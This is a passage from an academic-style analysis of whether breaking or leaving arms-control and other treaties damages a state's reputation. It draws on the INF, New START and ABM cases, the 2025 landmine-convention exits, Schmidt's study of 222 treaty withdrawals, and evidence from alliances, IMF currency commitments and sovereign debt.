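Dodge's contrast between an America that follows treaties to the letter and adversaries that ignore them is too simple. According to Roberts, the United States was itself formally in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention for over two years because it had not passed the necessary legislation. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the Obama administration repeatedly certified that Russia was complying with New START. The critics' charge is strongest where a government knows of a violation but makes no specific demand and withholds nothing in response.

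### When a penalty becomes a price

Brewster (2013), in *Pricing Compliance*, argues that a treaty's formal penalty can sometimes replace the reputational loss from a violation. Lawyers commonly assume instead that the violator suffers both, so that a treaty with a tribunal and fixed penalties deters violations better. Brewster uses the legal scholar Robert Cooter's distinction between a sanction, which punishes a forbidden act without excusing it, and a price, which a state can pay to do as it likes.

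Brewster thinks a penalty can reduce the harm a violation does to a state's reputation in two ways. If the penalty is too small to deter anyone, other governments may conclude that the treaty permits states to break the rule and pay. And because no one can force a state to pay, one that pays shows that it is still willing to cooperate.

In the earlier numerical example, a state caught cheating lost 18 in future agreements. With an even chance of getting caught, it would cheat only for a gain above 9. Suppose the treaty now lets it clear its name by accepting a penalty of 6. Its expected loss falls to 3, so adding the penalty makes cheating more attractive, since any gain above 3 is now enough.

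Brewster's main examples are economic, including the World Trade Organization, whose remedies cover only future harm. The United States imposed steel tariffs in March 2002 and lifted them in December 2003 after losing its case, so it paid no compensation for the 21 months they were in force. Governments may want this flexibility because they will promise more if they can get out of a promise in a bad year.

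Arms-control treaties rarely let a state break the rules in return for compensation, since no payment would make a neighbour safe from a hidden missile. The Iran nuclear deal came closer than most to permitting violations, because its reciprocity clause let Iran describe enrichment above the limits as a remedy the agreement allowed when other parties failed to comply. Governments that accepted this description had less reason to think Iran unreliable.

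### The end of the INF Treaty

The Obama administration privately told Moscow in 2013 that it suspected Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. That July it publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation and made its own, notably that American missile-defence launchers intended for Romania could also fire cruise missiles.

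After publicly accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty, the United States continued to observe both that treaty and New START. The sanctions it imposed on Russia in 2014 were over Ukraine, not the violation. Threatening to refuse future agreements would also have put little pressure on Moscow. In June 2013, Obama had proposed cutting deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, and Moscow had shown little interest even before the accusation became public.

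The treaty's commission for such disputes met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in December 2017. By then, an American general had told Congress that Russia had deployed the missile. The Trump administration identified it as the 9M729, restricted trade with two Russian companies involved, and began research on its own missile.

In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and the NATO allies jointly endorsed the accusation. The following month Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister and claimed a range of 480 km, just under the 500 km limit. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would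 have banned.

The American response to Russia's violation of the INF Treaty was mainly reciprocity, since both sides stopped observing the treaty. The response came five years after the United States publicly accused Russia, and in that time Russia tested and deployed its missile while the United States held back. Both countries were then free to build the missiles the treaty had banned, which is close to what a violator would hope for in Iklé's account.

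Changed interests also contributed to the US withdrawal. China, which the treaty did not bind, had built many missiles in the forbidden range, and Trump mentioned both China and Russia when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. The United States might have wanted to leave even if Russia had complied.

### The New START extension of 2021

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, and the United States and Russia could extend it once, by up to five years. In 2020 the Trump administration asked for a freeze on all warheads, including short-range ones, with closer verification, and a later agreement that would include China, in addition to an extension. Russia offered a one-year freeze but did not accept the verification, and Trump left office without a deal.

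Within days of becoming president, Joe Biden offered Russia the full five-year extension of New START, and the two governments completed it on 3 February 2021. The treaty's terms did not change, even though the INF Treaty had collapsed over Russian cheating a year and a half earlier. The extension is the clearest evidence in this history against the premise.

This case is an imperfect test because amending New START would have required a new Senate vote with only two weeks left before the treaty expired. The treaty also already provided for inspections, although the pandemic had halted them in 2020 (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). Still, the value each administration placed on a quick agreement explains the difference between them better than Russia's reputation does. The Trump administration's demand for closer verification is consistent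 with a learned distrust of Russia, but Biden's officials knew the same record and dropped the demand.

### Suspension and expiry

In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors from its bases. The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia was not complying with New START. On 21 February, Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation, saying the United States could not expect to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. He also wanted future talks to take account of British and French weapons. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits.

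The United States responded in kind by withholding its half-yearly data on its forces in March. On 1 June it stopped sending most of the notifications the treaty required and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. Both sides kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, so the dispute did not disrupt every nuclear agreement between them.

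On 2 June, the day after those countermeasures, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered talks without preconditions on what should replace New START. Moscow refused, arguing that it could not discuss nuclear weapons separately from American support for Ukraine. Russia, the violator, was the reluctant party, whereas the reputational argument implies that the injured state will be reluctant and the violator will have to persuade it to talk. The war had changed what Russia wanted from Washington, and refusing to talk gave Moscow some leverage.

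In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired, but he did not offer to bring back inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but according to the Russian account in Tuoi Tre's Vietnamese report *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, Washington never replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement, but saw little sign that they agreed on its contents.

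The American silence could reflect distrust, since Washington had good reason to be wary of a Russian promise it could not verify. But Washington's main demand was for China to join the next agreement, and Russia's record does not explain that. Kommersant's *Три в уме* gives estimates of about 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 620 for China, whose arsenal is growing fast. Beijing refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller. France and Britain, with about 290 and 225 warheads, give the same reason for rejecting Russia's demand that any wider agreement count their weapons. As Perkovich explains, American officials feel they must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, so a limit shared only with Russia suits them less than it did in 2010.

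Russian officials have blamed Washington since New START expired. In June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he had seen American signals of interest in talks, but that a full dialogue would require a change in US policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In July Russia's envoy in Geneva said the treaty had lapsed because the United States wanted to keep its nuclear options open, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the state news agency Sputnik. On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman called for urgent negotiations, while Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming them. Ryabkov said the two countries' officials were meeting only occasionally, at multilateral events, according to Mironov's *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности* (2026). In November Russia's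 military allies joined it in regretting that its offer had come to nothing, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

At Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date (Channel NewsAsia, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal two- or three-country arms-control talks soon (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

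If Washington and Moscow negotiate again and the United States demands many more inspections than New START's 18 a year for the same kinds of weapons, that would suggest that Russia faced tougher terms because it had shut inspectors out. The demand would be much weaker evidence of reputational damage if the United States wanted more inspections because the new treaty covered short-range warheads, which are small and easy to hide.

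## Leaving a treaty openly and what it costs

Russia and the United States both escaped the INF Treaty's limits, Russia by secretly building a banned missile and the United States by withdrawing with six months' notice. If other governments barely mind an open withdrawal, a state that has come to dislike a treaty won't stay in it to protect its reputation, though it may withdraw openly instead of cheating for that reason.

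### What an exit clause allows

Most modern treaties contain a clause on leaving. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) reviewed the model clauses that governments draw on and found that the great majority let a state leave without giving a reason, most often after a period of notice. Arms-control treaties usually require more. The ABM Treaty let a party leave only if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests", and the party had to describe those events in its notice. But the departing state alone judged whether they had happened.

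| Agreement | Notice | What the leaving state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Cite a threat to its supreme interests; notify the Security Council too |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Same |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Cite a threat to its supreme interests |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Same |
| Ottawa landmine convention | 6 months, or until the end of a war the state is fighting | Explain its reasons in full |
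| New START | 3 months | Cite a threat to its supreme interests |
| Iran nuclear deal | No exit clause | Nothing |

A state that follows the treaty's withdrawal procedure is in a different legal position from one that cheats. It must still answer for violations it committed before leaving, but its former partners can't bring its later conduct before the treaty's tribunal or treat the exit as a breach that entitles them to retaliate. They can still put pressure on it by other means, though Helfer doubts that they often will. American law authorises trade sanctions against countries that defy the international whaling rules, even those that have left the whaling convention, but the studies he cites found that the United States had never imposed any. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that a country leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not "off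 the hook" with the Security Council, which could treat the exit itself as a threat to peace.

Negotiators accept exit clauses because governments sign more readily, and promise more, when they can get out of a bargain that goes wrong. But partners who expect a departure have less reason to invest in complying. Omitting the clause doesn't necessarily keep members in. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the World Health Organization early in the Cold War, even though its constitution had no provision for leaving. They returned within a few years, and the organisation treated them as having been temporarily absent.

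### Why leaving can show respect for the rules

Secret cheating is often possible and hard to catch, so a government that leaves a treaty openly has rejected an easier option. Helfer argues that by announcing its exit and opening itself to scrutiny, such a government "demonstrates a kind of respect for international law". He expects an occasional exit to harm a state about as much as declining to join a treaty, and much less than breaking one.

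In the missile example, if B always gives notice before it builds, A scores 3 a year until B leaves and 1 a year in the arms race afterwards. This is never worse than the 1 a year it would get without a treaty, so A can gain from signing even if it expects B to leave in five years. If A expects B to cheat, signing could leave it worse off than having no treaty.

This works only if A can catch up during the notice period. Three months is very little time to develop a missile, and B may have spent its years in the treaty preparing. Helfer raises this worry about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a member build nuclear plants for peaceful purposes, leave at 90 days' notice and then use the plants to make weapons. He thinks a state that takes a treaty's benefits and leaves before doing its own part damages its reputation about as much as one that cheats. According to Washington, North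 Korea had been violating the treaty for years before it left, so using the exit clause did little for its reputation.

Helfer also expects other governments to consider how often a state leaves treaties and what reasons it gives. They learn little from one exit by a state that belongs to hundreds of treaties, but a string of exits and refusals to join suggests that the state avoids cooperation in general. A government can limit the damage to its reputation by explaining why it left. In March 2005 the United States left a protocol that gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about the treatment of foreigners under arrest. The court had ruled against it in cases involving foreigners on death row. A State Department spokesman said that the United States would comply with the existing judgments and remain in the main convention, and pointed out that 70% of that convention's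 members had never joined the protocol.

### What happened after 222 exits

Helfer presented these claims as conjectures. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt tested the consequences of leaving a treaty by examining whether other states later join fewer treaties with the state that left. He compared three explanations that differ on which states would do so and when.

| Explanation | Fellow members of the treaty | Non-members | Timing |
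|---|---|---|---|
| Interests have shifted, and the exit is a symptom | Cooperate less | No clear prediction | The decline starts before the exit |
| The leaver gets a general reputation for unreliability | Cooperate less | Cooperate less | After the exit |
| The exit damages relations with those left behind | Cooperate less | Carry on as before | After the exit |

His data come from the UN's public register of treaties and cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, with 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. He excluded withdrawals that states had coordinated, such as the dissolution of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. That left 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while others stayed bound. Because one exit tends to prompt others, he focused on the 222 that were the first from their treaties.

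For each year, Schmidt counted the treaties a state ratified that the leaver already belonged to. In 1975, for instance, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified. He then matched each fellow member of the abandoned treaty with up to five non-members that had similar trade and treaty ties with the leaver in the four years before the exit. He also matched them on power, level of democracy and how often they had been joining treaties with the leaver.

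The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. In Schmidt's hypothetical example, the average number of new shared treaties falls by 1 among members after an exit, from 1.5 to 0.5, and by 0.5 among non-members, from 1 to 0.5. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the exit accounts for the extra 0.5 drop among members.

In the real data, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the state that left, relative to non-members, over the seven years after its exit. The gap was 5.3% after one year and peaked at 9.8% after four. A typical treaty had about 25 members, which together would otherwise have made about 368 such ratifications in seven years, so the estimate implies 29 fewer. Schmidt found no statistically significant change among non-members. His summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, which published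 the study, gives the drop as 7 to 8%.

Schmidt found little evidence that shifting interests explain the drop in members' cooperation after a state leaves a treaty. When he reran the analysis with each exit dated two years earlier, cooperation did not fall before the real exit. States that left ratified fewer treaties afterwards, but the decline was not specific to treaties with their former partners.

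The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. A more conventional regression in the appendix shows a fall of only 2 to 3.4%. Schmidt prefers the matched estimate because the conventional method is biased when states exit repeatedly. The regression also shows no clear effect for exits before about 1980 or for treaties with fewer than 19 members.

Even the larger figure is a modest deterrent. In the earlier numerical example, future agreements were worth 10 a year and the discount factor was 0.9. Assuming that every future partner is a fellow member, losing 7.9% of those agreements would mean a loss of about 3.7 in today's terms if it lasted seven years, and about 7.1 if it were permanent. A government that stood to gain more than that would leave. The loss would be smaller for a state that could turn to non-members.

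### Damaged relations or damaged reputation

Exits are public, so Schmidt reasons that members and non-members have the same information. If states took an exit as evidence that the leaver was unreliable, both groups would pull back from the leaver. Since only members did, he concludes that the exit damages the leaver's relations with the remaining members. Those states had shared a commitment with the leaver, they bear the material consequences, and they often have to defend the treaty in public.

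This counts against the reputational argument, which relies on third states, like C in the missile example, drawing lessons. The non-members in Schmidt's study are in C's position and seem to have drawn none.

Outsiders, however, may have had less information to learn from. In Guzman's theory, observers need to know how much a state gives up by complying, and members know this better than outsiders because they have had to keep the treaty themselves. Schmidt considers the possibility that outsiders never hear of some exits. If that explained the gap between the two groups, the gap should be widest for small, obscure treaties, but it is widest for large ones. This counts against ignorance of the exit as the explanation, but outsiders can know that a state has left without knowing whether it had a good reason.

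Outsiders may also have less reason to care about an exit. Ratifying a treaty with a hundred members requires little trust in any one of them, so an outsider could think worse of the leaver and ratify anyway. Its distrust would show more clearly in two-party deals, which Schmidt leaves out. The members also had little need to trust the leaver in particular, which makes their reaction look more like resentment than calculation. Outsiders' ratifications do appear to dip slightly after exits by major powers, whose reliability matters to more states.

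A more basic problem is that nearly all these exits were lawful. The departing state had never promised to stay, and it broke no promise to non-members. Helfer and Guzman would both expect outsiders to react little. In Guzman's theory, observers revise their opinion of a state only when its conduct surprises them. The result therefore weakens the claim that leaving a treaty damages a state's reputation everywhere, but it isn't evidence of how outsiders react to cheating.

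Among states that dealt directly with the departing state, a damaged relationship is also hard to separate from a reputation. A member that signs fewer agreements with the departing state because that state let it down has also learned from past conduct. Schmidt found that the drop was about the same whether or not the departing state changed its leader within six years. This is evidence against Brewster's suggestion that a new government can shed its predecessor's record. It fits a lasting judgment of the country at least as well as it fits anger at the leader who decided to leave.

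### France and NATO, 1966

Schmidt's case study is a widely expected exit. President Charles de Gaulle had spoken of quitting NATO since 1958, and in March 1966 he announced that France was leaving the agreement that governed allied forces on its soil. France remained in the alliance, but NATO had to move its headquarters to Brussels, and the American defence secretary estimated that leaving France would cost $175 million to $275 million.

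President Lyndon Johnson told American diplomats to avoid recriminations and reprisals, but his officials were angry. When de Gaulle said that American troops must leave France, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether that included those buried in military cemeteries. American and West German officials then pressed for tougher terms for the French troops stationed in Germany. From 1966, NATO members' ratifications of treaties with France fell relative to those of other states. They recovered by 1972, after de Gaulle's death, and Schmidt notes that many allies had expected to wait until he was gone. This is the opposite of Schmidt's general finding on changes of leader, and he suggests that France may be an exception.

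Nobody outside NATO seems to have concluded that French promises were worthless. Schmidt found no comment on the crisis from Japanese officials in two months of *The Japan Times*, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris said that Moscow would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. But the Soviet Union stood to gain from a split in NATO, so its offer shows that it wanted France as a partner, not whether it considered France reliable.

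The remaining members of a treaty may also repair it without the state that left. In a later study, Schmidt found that withdrawal increased the number of reforms in that treaty but had a larger effect in the opposite direction on similar treaties with comparable memberships, reducing reforms there.

### How much this says about arms control

Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and Schmidt's security category also includes treaties on narcotics and policing. The study excludes two-party treaties such as the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. It also omits states that stop complying without giving notice, because the UN register records only formal steps. Schmidt argues that including such cases would probably increase the estimated damage, which is reasonable but untested.

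The study counts ratifications without weighting them by importance, so a state that joined five minor conventions with the leaver but refused it a missile treaty would appear more cooperative than one that did the reverse. The study is still relevant to arms control because it found that exits from security and economic treaties also reduced members' cooperation on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a weaker effect on security and economic cooperation. Schmidt attributes the difference to the direct harm that security and economic exits do to the remaining members. But there were so few security exits that the finding rests almost entirely on economic treaties.

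### Investors and voters at the UN

Other research suggests that outsiders do react when a state leaves an international organisation. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue that membership is a public commitment, so leaving makes others doubt the state's remaining commitments. They report that withdrawal is associated with worse political risk ratings, lower investor confidence and a lower chance of election to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. They also report that other states become less likely to sign later treaties with the state that left. The damage to a state's reputation varies with the prior reputations of both the state and the organisation.

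Investors did not belong to the organisation, and often neither did most of the governments that vote in Security Council elections, so their reactions are closer to what Guzman predicts than anything in Schmidt's data. But states sometimes leave organisations during a crisis that would frighten investors anyway. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger were under military rule when they left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025, and a bank that then raised its estimate of the risk of lending to them may have been reacting to the coups. A poor risk rating is also weak evidence of whether a government would keep a missile limit.

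Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found limited material consequences for states that left the economic organisations they examined. They had expected this, partly because states tend to leave where they have little to lose and can find substitutes. A state with more at stake might suffer more, but is therefore less likely to leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026), a policy brief drawing on 488 exits since 1914, describes withdrawals as often strategic, costly and temporary. A government that leaves to force a reform and then returns has not shown that it rejects the obligations.

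Counting exits is a poor way to judge reliability. Bang-Jensen, in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, counted more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 and found that the states most likely to leave included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, even after allowing for how many treaties they had joined. Few governments would call these countries unreliable. Some of the exits were from old labour conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protection, and states with stronger women's rights were more likely to leave these. Bang-Jensen calls such exits principled, because the state objects to what the treaty stands for. In a pragmatic exit, a state leaves to escape the consequences of a present or future violation, as she argues Burundi did when it left the International Criminal Court. Treaty partners have much more reason to worry about pragmatic exits. Two arms-control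 cases show how differently governments can judge the reasons for leaving.

### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty prevented the United States from building defences against missiles from terrorists or "rogue states", a threat that had hardly existed when the superpowers signed the treaty in 1972. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

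On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Presidents Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. As the only other major power in the ABM Treaty, Russia had more reason than any other state to distrust American promises, yet it signed a new agreement within six months of the US announcing its withdrawal.

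Putin also wanted that promise in a legally binding treaty, whereas Bush had suggested that each side simply announce its own cuts. The text Putin accepted had no inspections of its own and let either side leave at three months' notice without citing its supreme interests. His demand for a binding treaty might suggest that the ABM exit had made Russia wary, but Russia did not get, or did not insist on, the safeguards that a wary partner would want. It was risking little, because it was short of money and would have had to retire many of its warheads anyway.

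The exit did have drawbacks for Washington. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Both countries had ratified that treaty, but it had never come into force. When they signed New START in 2010, Russia declared that a large enough build-up in American missile defences would justify withdrawing from it. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as an answer to the American exit. These reactions look more like reciprocity and fear of American defences than doubt that America would keep its agreements.

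Moscow never accepted that the exit was justified, but it accepted that the United States had a right to leave, and it had known since Bush's election campaign that he wanted to. The case therefore supports the view that an expected and lawful exit need not prevent a new agreement, at least when both sides want one and it requires little of either.

### The landmine exits of 2025

Many observers sympathised with five states' reasons for leaving the Ottawa landmine convention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025, and their exits, the first in the convention's history, took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has laid mines across Ukraine, and all five said they might need mines to defend themselves.

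The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was gravely concerned, and the Red Cross and anti-landmine campaigners condemned the decisions to leave. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, and its foreign minister regretted Finland's choice because it would weaken the stigma against landmines. Other allies mostly treated the choice as one for the departing states to make.

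The limited measurable evidence shows little penalty so far. In June 2025, seven weeks after its parliament voted to leave the convention, Latvia won a temporary seat on the Security Council with 178 votes in an uncontested election. In September, the European Union provisionally allotted Poland about €44 billion in defence loans, the largest share of any member. Every other EU state either belonged to the convention or was also leaving it. Neither case is a strict test, because EU governments wanted Poland well armed for the same reason that Poland wanted mines, and voters at the UN had other things to consider. It is also early, since the gap that Schmidt measured peaked only in the fourth year.

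Ukraine's attempt to suspend its obligations under the same convention drew a different legal response. A member at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends, so in July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the convention instead. Several members objected that the convention does not permit suspension. Ukraine had the strongest military reason of all to stop complying, and many of its partners were arming it. The objections to its procedure suggest, as Helfer argued, that governments care about how a state stops complying as well as why.

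The five states that left kept the ban while they felt fairly safe and dropped it when the threat from Russia made mines seem useful. Partners can infer that these states would probably keep another ban on weapons for defending a border only as long as they felt safe. Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025 for much the same reason. On Downs and Jones's account, the exits are not evidence about other kinds of agreement, because a threat from Russia gives Lithuania no reason to break its promises on tariffs or fishing.

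## Evidence from alliances, debts and other commitments

Schmidt's study covers few exits from security treaties, and there is even less data on secret violations. But governments also promise to defend allies, repay loans and not restrict foreign payments. Researchers can count how often governments break these promises and measure what follows, so they can test parts of the reputational argument that the treaty record does not settle.

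### Why a high compliance rate proves little

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare researchers who study treaty compliance to a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and 15 in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, who is easier to play. Governments also choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

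The missing measure is depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A cap of 100 missiles is deep for a state that planned to build 300 but has no depth for one that planned 90. Both may comply for decades, but only the first has given anything up. Since nobody can directly observe what a state would have done without the treaty, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the treaty was signed or from the trend before that.

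In their model of a tariff treaty, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement, and each can punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a time. With a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

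The missile example works the same way. B gains 1 point by cheating for a year and loses 2 points in each year of the arms race that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-year arms race is enough to deter B. If the military lead were worth 7 points instead of 4, deterrence would take three years. If it were worth 22, even an endless arms race would not deter B, which would gain 19 points by cheating and lose a discounted total of only 18.

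Many arms-control promises have been shallow, including Russia's in the Moscow Treaty of 2002, so keeping them is weak evidence of a state's reliability. The INF Treaty was much deeper, since the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. Russia began violating it only after its inspections had ended. One treaty cannot establish a pattern, but Downs and colleagues would expect a deep agreement to be violated in that order, after inspections stopped.

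### Currency promises and the governments that make them

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of a legal promise concerns foreign exchange. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty must let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current bills. Members may delay acceptance indefinitely but cannot withdraw it. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that a member had only a 50% chance of accepting within 31 years of joining. The Fund offered no direct reward for accepting and seldom punished violations, so most of the pressure to comply had to come from banks, traders and investors.

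Simmons argued that accepting Article VIII raises expectations, which makes a later violation more damaging to a government's reputation. To find out who complied, she studied governments that had accepted the duty between 1982 and 1995, allowing for shocks such as swings in world interest rates. Two influences stood out:

- A large rise in violations among a country's neighbours (two standard deviations) increased its own predicted chance of violating by 62 percentage points.
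- An equally large improvement in the rule of law at home reduced that chance by 45 points.

Simmons explains both results by reputation. Investors cannot easily punish a whole region, and they may blame widespread violations on an emergency and learn little about any one government. A country known for respecting property rights has more to lose from a violation. Her explanation is close to Guzman's view that only surprising conduct changes a reputation. But neighbours also suffer the same crises, as Latin American countries did in the 1980s, and might restrict payments together even if none of them cared what investors thought. Her controls reduce this problem but do not remove it.

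She also compared governments that had accepted the duty with those that had not. According to von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), those that had accepted it were up to 27% less likely to restrict payments, after controlling for other factors. The paper reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997.

Von Stein doubted that the promise caused the difference, because the Fund usually urged governments to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the last few years before signing. Countries within four years of signing already behaved like signatories.

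Some of the causes of that change are hard to measure, such as a finance minister's conversion to free-market economics. Von Stein therefore built a model with three linked equations, which predict whether a state signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. The model also estimates whether unmeasured influences on signing affect restrictions. Among signatories, the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured influences that made a government more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. Once von Stein allowed for this, the legal promise seemed to have little effect of its own.

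Governments might instead have removed their restrictions early to earn a good reputation before signing. Von Stein points out that restrictions became more common again after the year of signature, which would have wasted the effort to build a reputation. Countries that eventually signed had also behaved differently from those that never signed, long before signing was a prospect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. They objected that von Stein's estimates depend on strong statistical assumptions. When they matched similar observations before estimating the effect, they got results close to Simmons's original ones. But matching can only make countries alike in ways that researchers have measured, and von Stein was mainly concerned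 with differences they had not measured. The 27% is therefore better treated as an upper estimate than as the effect of the promise itself.

Arms control offers less opportunity for this kind of screening. The Fund could wait until a government had shown that it was ready, whereas the United States negotiated missile limits with the Soviet Union because it feared Soviet missiles. States can instead screen partners through a treaty's terms, since a state that plans to cheat has more reason to refuse inspectors. Even if such a treaty constrains no one, partners can learn something from it about what a government intends now. It protects them much less if those intentions change.

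### Alliances after a broken promise

Alliances are the well-studied commitments most similar to arms-control treaties. They concern a state's survival, and researchers have records of them going back to 1816. The main question is whether a state that abandons an ally finds fewer allies later.

Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) found that a leader's failure to honour past alliances made new ones less likely. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), by Mark Crescenzi and three co-authors, found that between 1816 and 2000 states preferred partners that had kept their promises to other allies. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor report in *No False Promises* that Brad LeVeck and Neil Narang later reached a similar conclusion about states that had defaulted on an alliance.

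In these studies, the states drawing the lesson were often not the ones that had been let down, like C in the missile example. The studies therefore support the inference that is hardest to establish for arms control. Schmidt found no such reaction to treaty exits among outsiders, but abandoning an ally in wartime is usually a breach, and a new defence pact requires far more trust than a large treaty does.

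Reputation also appears to affect the terms of alliances. Michaela Mattes reported in 2012 that two states of similar power were more likely to write safeguards into an alliance, such as closer military coordination, if one of them had broken an earlier alliance. The arms-control equivalent would be demanding more inspectors.

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances can vary widely with the definition of a violation. Alan Sabrosky estimated in 1980 that states had honoured only 27% of their alliances when war came. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell compared each state's conduct with what its treaty required, and put the figure at about 75%. Many supposed betrayals were cases that the treaty did not cover. In 1914, for instance, Italy could argue that it owed Austria-Hungary no help because their alliance was defensive and Austria-Hungary had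 attacked Serbia.

Italy's next move shows how easily need can outweigh a poor record. In April 1915, while still formally allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, it secretly agreed to enter the war on the side of Britain, France and Russia in return for territory. Its new partners were well placed to know that Italy would abandon an ally, because their agreement required it to.

A state with a bad record may also form fewer alliances because it wants fewer. A government that left its ally to fight alone may have lost interest in foreign commitments, and counting treaties cannot fully separate its reluctance from other states' distrust. An ally's failure to fight is visible to everyone within weeks, so the alliance evidence is of very little use for judging promises that a state can break in secret.

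### What lenders charge after a default

Lenders charge higher interest to governments they distrust. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz studied three centuries of lending to governments to find out whether investors learn from a borrower's record. He distinguished three kinds of borrower. Stalwarts repay even in bad times, fair-weather borrowers repay only in good times, and lemons may default at any time.

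Investors cannot see which kind of borrower they are dealing with, so they charge new borrowers more, then less as they repay. In Tomz's account, they also consider circumstances, so a default during a worldwide slump does little harm to a fair-weather borrower, because investors expected it. Repaying during a slump can improve a borrower's reputation. He argues that Argentina benefited in this way when it kept paying in the 1930s while most of Latin America defaulted. His theory closely resembles Guzman's, but the evidence for it is much better, because lenders' expectations are visible in bond prices before and after each surprise.

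It is less certain how long the distrust lasts. The economists Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza estimated in 2009 that defaulters paid about 4 percentage points more in interest in the first year after a default and 2.5 points more in the second. They detected no difference after that. Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch found longer-lasting effects in a 2013 study of 180 debt restructurings in 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Governments that had imposed larger losses on their creditors later paid higher interest and were shut out of the markets for longer.

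If arms-control partners forgave within two years, reputation would deter about as little as it does when a leader looks only two years ahead.

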